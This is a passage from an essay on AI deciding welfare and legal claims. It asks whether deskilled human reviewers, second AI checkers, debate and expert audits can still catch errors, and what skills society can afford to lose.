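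This assumes that the reviewer doesn't defer to the machine. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they were given a wrong suggestion that they believed came from an AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem. Even a practised reviewer can perform like a deskilled one if she reads the AI's answer first.

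### Reasons, responsibility and a hearing

People also want review for purposes other than correcting errors, and some of these don't require the same skill.

A reviewer who gives reasons must understand the rule well enough to know whether the reasons support the result. If a claimant asks why her doctor's letter didn't count, a deskilled reviewer can read out the AI's explanation but can't say whether such letters normally count or what a better one would contain.

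Understanding a rule also means knowing when to make an exception. Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three language models with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced the legal rule against justice in the individual case. The models, when told to follow the law, largely ignored justice. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not.

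Some people will consider this a strength, since a claimant's charm shouldn't affect her benefits. But it is a weakness where legislators have deliberately left room for mercy. A deskilled reviewer might still have some of the ability the models lacked, because lay people in Katz and Zamir's experiments also took justice into account. However, she may recognise that a result is harsh without knowing whether the rule allows her to change it.

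Holding a reviewer responsible makes sense only if she could have decided otherwise. A reviewer who has lost her skills has the legal power to overturn a refusal but little basis for using it, so it would be unfair to blame her for upholding a bad one. The managers who bought the system and let their staff fall out of practice had real choices, and the law could hold them responsible even if there were no reviewer. Her signature may even make this harder, since it suggests that she made the decision.

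Hearing a claimant out mostly requires attention, so a patient listener with no casework experience can do it, and can also correct plain mistakes of fact. Somebody cleared Catherine Taylor's housing file by checking whether the record was right, and some of the Texas magistrates' unusual decisions came from wrongly entered data. An agency could staff a service like this without reserving any routine cases.

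But a listener needs some experience to know which details matter. Suppose a claimant mentions that her sister now cooks all her meals. An experienced officer would ask whether she can still cook for herself, because the answer may decide the claim. A newcomer might only note that she has family support. If the newcomer passes every detail to the AI, the claimant has had help presenting her case, but no human has reviewed it.

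Some people prefer a machine to a human listener. Huq cites users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". He suggests that people on welfare, who often face stigma, might also find a machine easier to deal with. This is a good reason to make a hearing before a human optional.

A fully deskilled reviewer can therefore still listen and correct obvious factual mistakes. That may be enough for a parking fine, but a claimant who disputes a disability assessment also needs someone who can judge the assessment. If the agency offers her only a listener, it should not call that a review, and the process probably wouldn't count as one under the European guidelines.

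### Could something else do the checking?

A second AI could check every decision, including those that nobody appeals. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than one company's models reviewing their own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one AI judge made on a health benchmark. Three other models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, about twice the 27.5 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Across the paper's tests, combining the three models' verdicts never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers picked that judge after seeing the results.

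Suppose two AIs each get 200 of 10,000 claims wrong, and half of those errors are the same. They will agree on the wrong answer in 100 cases, which nobody will notice. They will disagree on another 200, and each will be right in half of them. The agency has reduced the work to 200 difficult cases, but the person who settles them needs to be good at the job and will see few ordinary claims to practise on.

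A less skilled reviewer might manage with help from the machines. Margondai and colleagues describe experiments in which AIs debated a question before a weaker judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 60 to 88 per cent when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings. A benefits reviewer can usually read the whole file, so she more often struggles to understand it than to obtain it. Debate is still worth testing with people who have never decided a claim.

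An AI checker may also be inconsistent. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that their answers changed over time, so two AIs might disagree about a claim only because one company had updated its model. Human judges are inconsistent too, as the asylum decisions in Miami showed.

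An audit can show how often the AI is wrong, including in cases where people never complain. To estimate an error rate of about 2 per cent to within half a percentage point, an agency would need to check roughly 3,000 randomly chosen decisions. A lender could eventually see which approved borrowers repaid, but in benefits work somebody has to decide what the right answer was.

If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of a sample of 3,000 cases and the auditors in 5 per cent, the AI will have made 60 errors and the auditors 150. Most of the disagreements will be the auditors' fault, and an agency that took their word would conclude that the AI was far worse than it is. The agency needs several good people to look again at the disputed files, so auditing a better machine requires more skilled auditors. The audit would also give six people practice on 500 cases each.

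Specialists could check the system instead of individual cases. Wu and colleagues asked 29 doctors to help rate 4,249 possible treatment steps, then used the ratings to test 49 AI systems. The program that scored the systems' answers agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another. A benefits agency could similarly test every new version of its software against answers from a few dozen experts.

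Those experts would still need to know the work. Software engineers can find an out-of-date database or flawed training data, which Huq's right would cover, but they can't tell from the code that the system consistently misreads a rule about disability. Vaccaro and colleagues faced a similar problem with their AI researchers and used a model from a different family to audit their work, but acknowledged that agreement between models does not prove accuracy.

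Even with these alternatives, an agency still needs people who can recognise a right answer, though possibly far fewer of them. An audit can lead to a better system for future claimants, but someone whose case wasn't in the sample still needs a way to get her own decision corrected. The same skilled staff could handle both audits and appeals, which would be cheaper than keeping a separate group in practice for each.

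### Which skills can we afford to lose?

People have given up many skills without much harm. Calculators took over a lot of mental arithmetic, for example, apparently without making students worse at mathematics. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in MindBlog's *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes that human ability lies partly in networks of people who rely on one another. No one person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and many others.

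The pencil example is reassuring only as long as the foresters and chemists remain. A claimant doesn't need to know how to assess her own disability if somebody else does. The loss becomes serious if every agency automates the same work at about the same time, leaving nobody in the network with the skill.

Even losing a skill everywhere can be harmless if people can check the result another way. Anyone can check a calculator with another calculator or slowly on paper, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Much adjudication is like this. If a claimant's income must be below a fixed amount, the agency can let its officers lose their speed at adding up payslips.

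Other rules use words such as "reasonable" or "good cause". What counts as a good reason for missing an appointment can change, and it depends partly on the judgement of people who have seen many excuses. Huq recognises that human decisions can keep the law open to revision in this way, but thinks other institutions could do this. A legislature could rewrite the rule, but it may need experienced officers to notice that the rule has become unfair.

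Margondai and colleagues distinguish between knowing what one wants and being able to check that one has got it. Handing work to machines doesn't obviously weaken people's knowledge of what they want, so voters could still decide how generous disability benefits should be long after the last assessor had retired. They would find it much harder to tell whether the AI was paying benefits to the right people.
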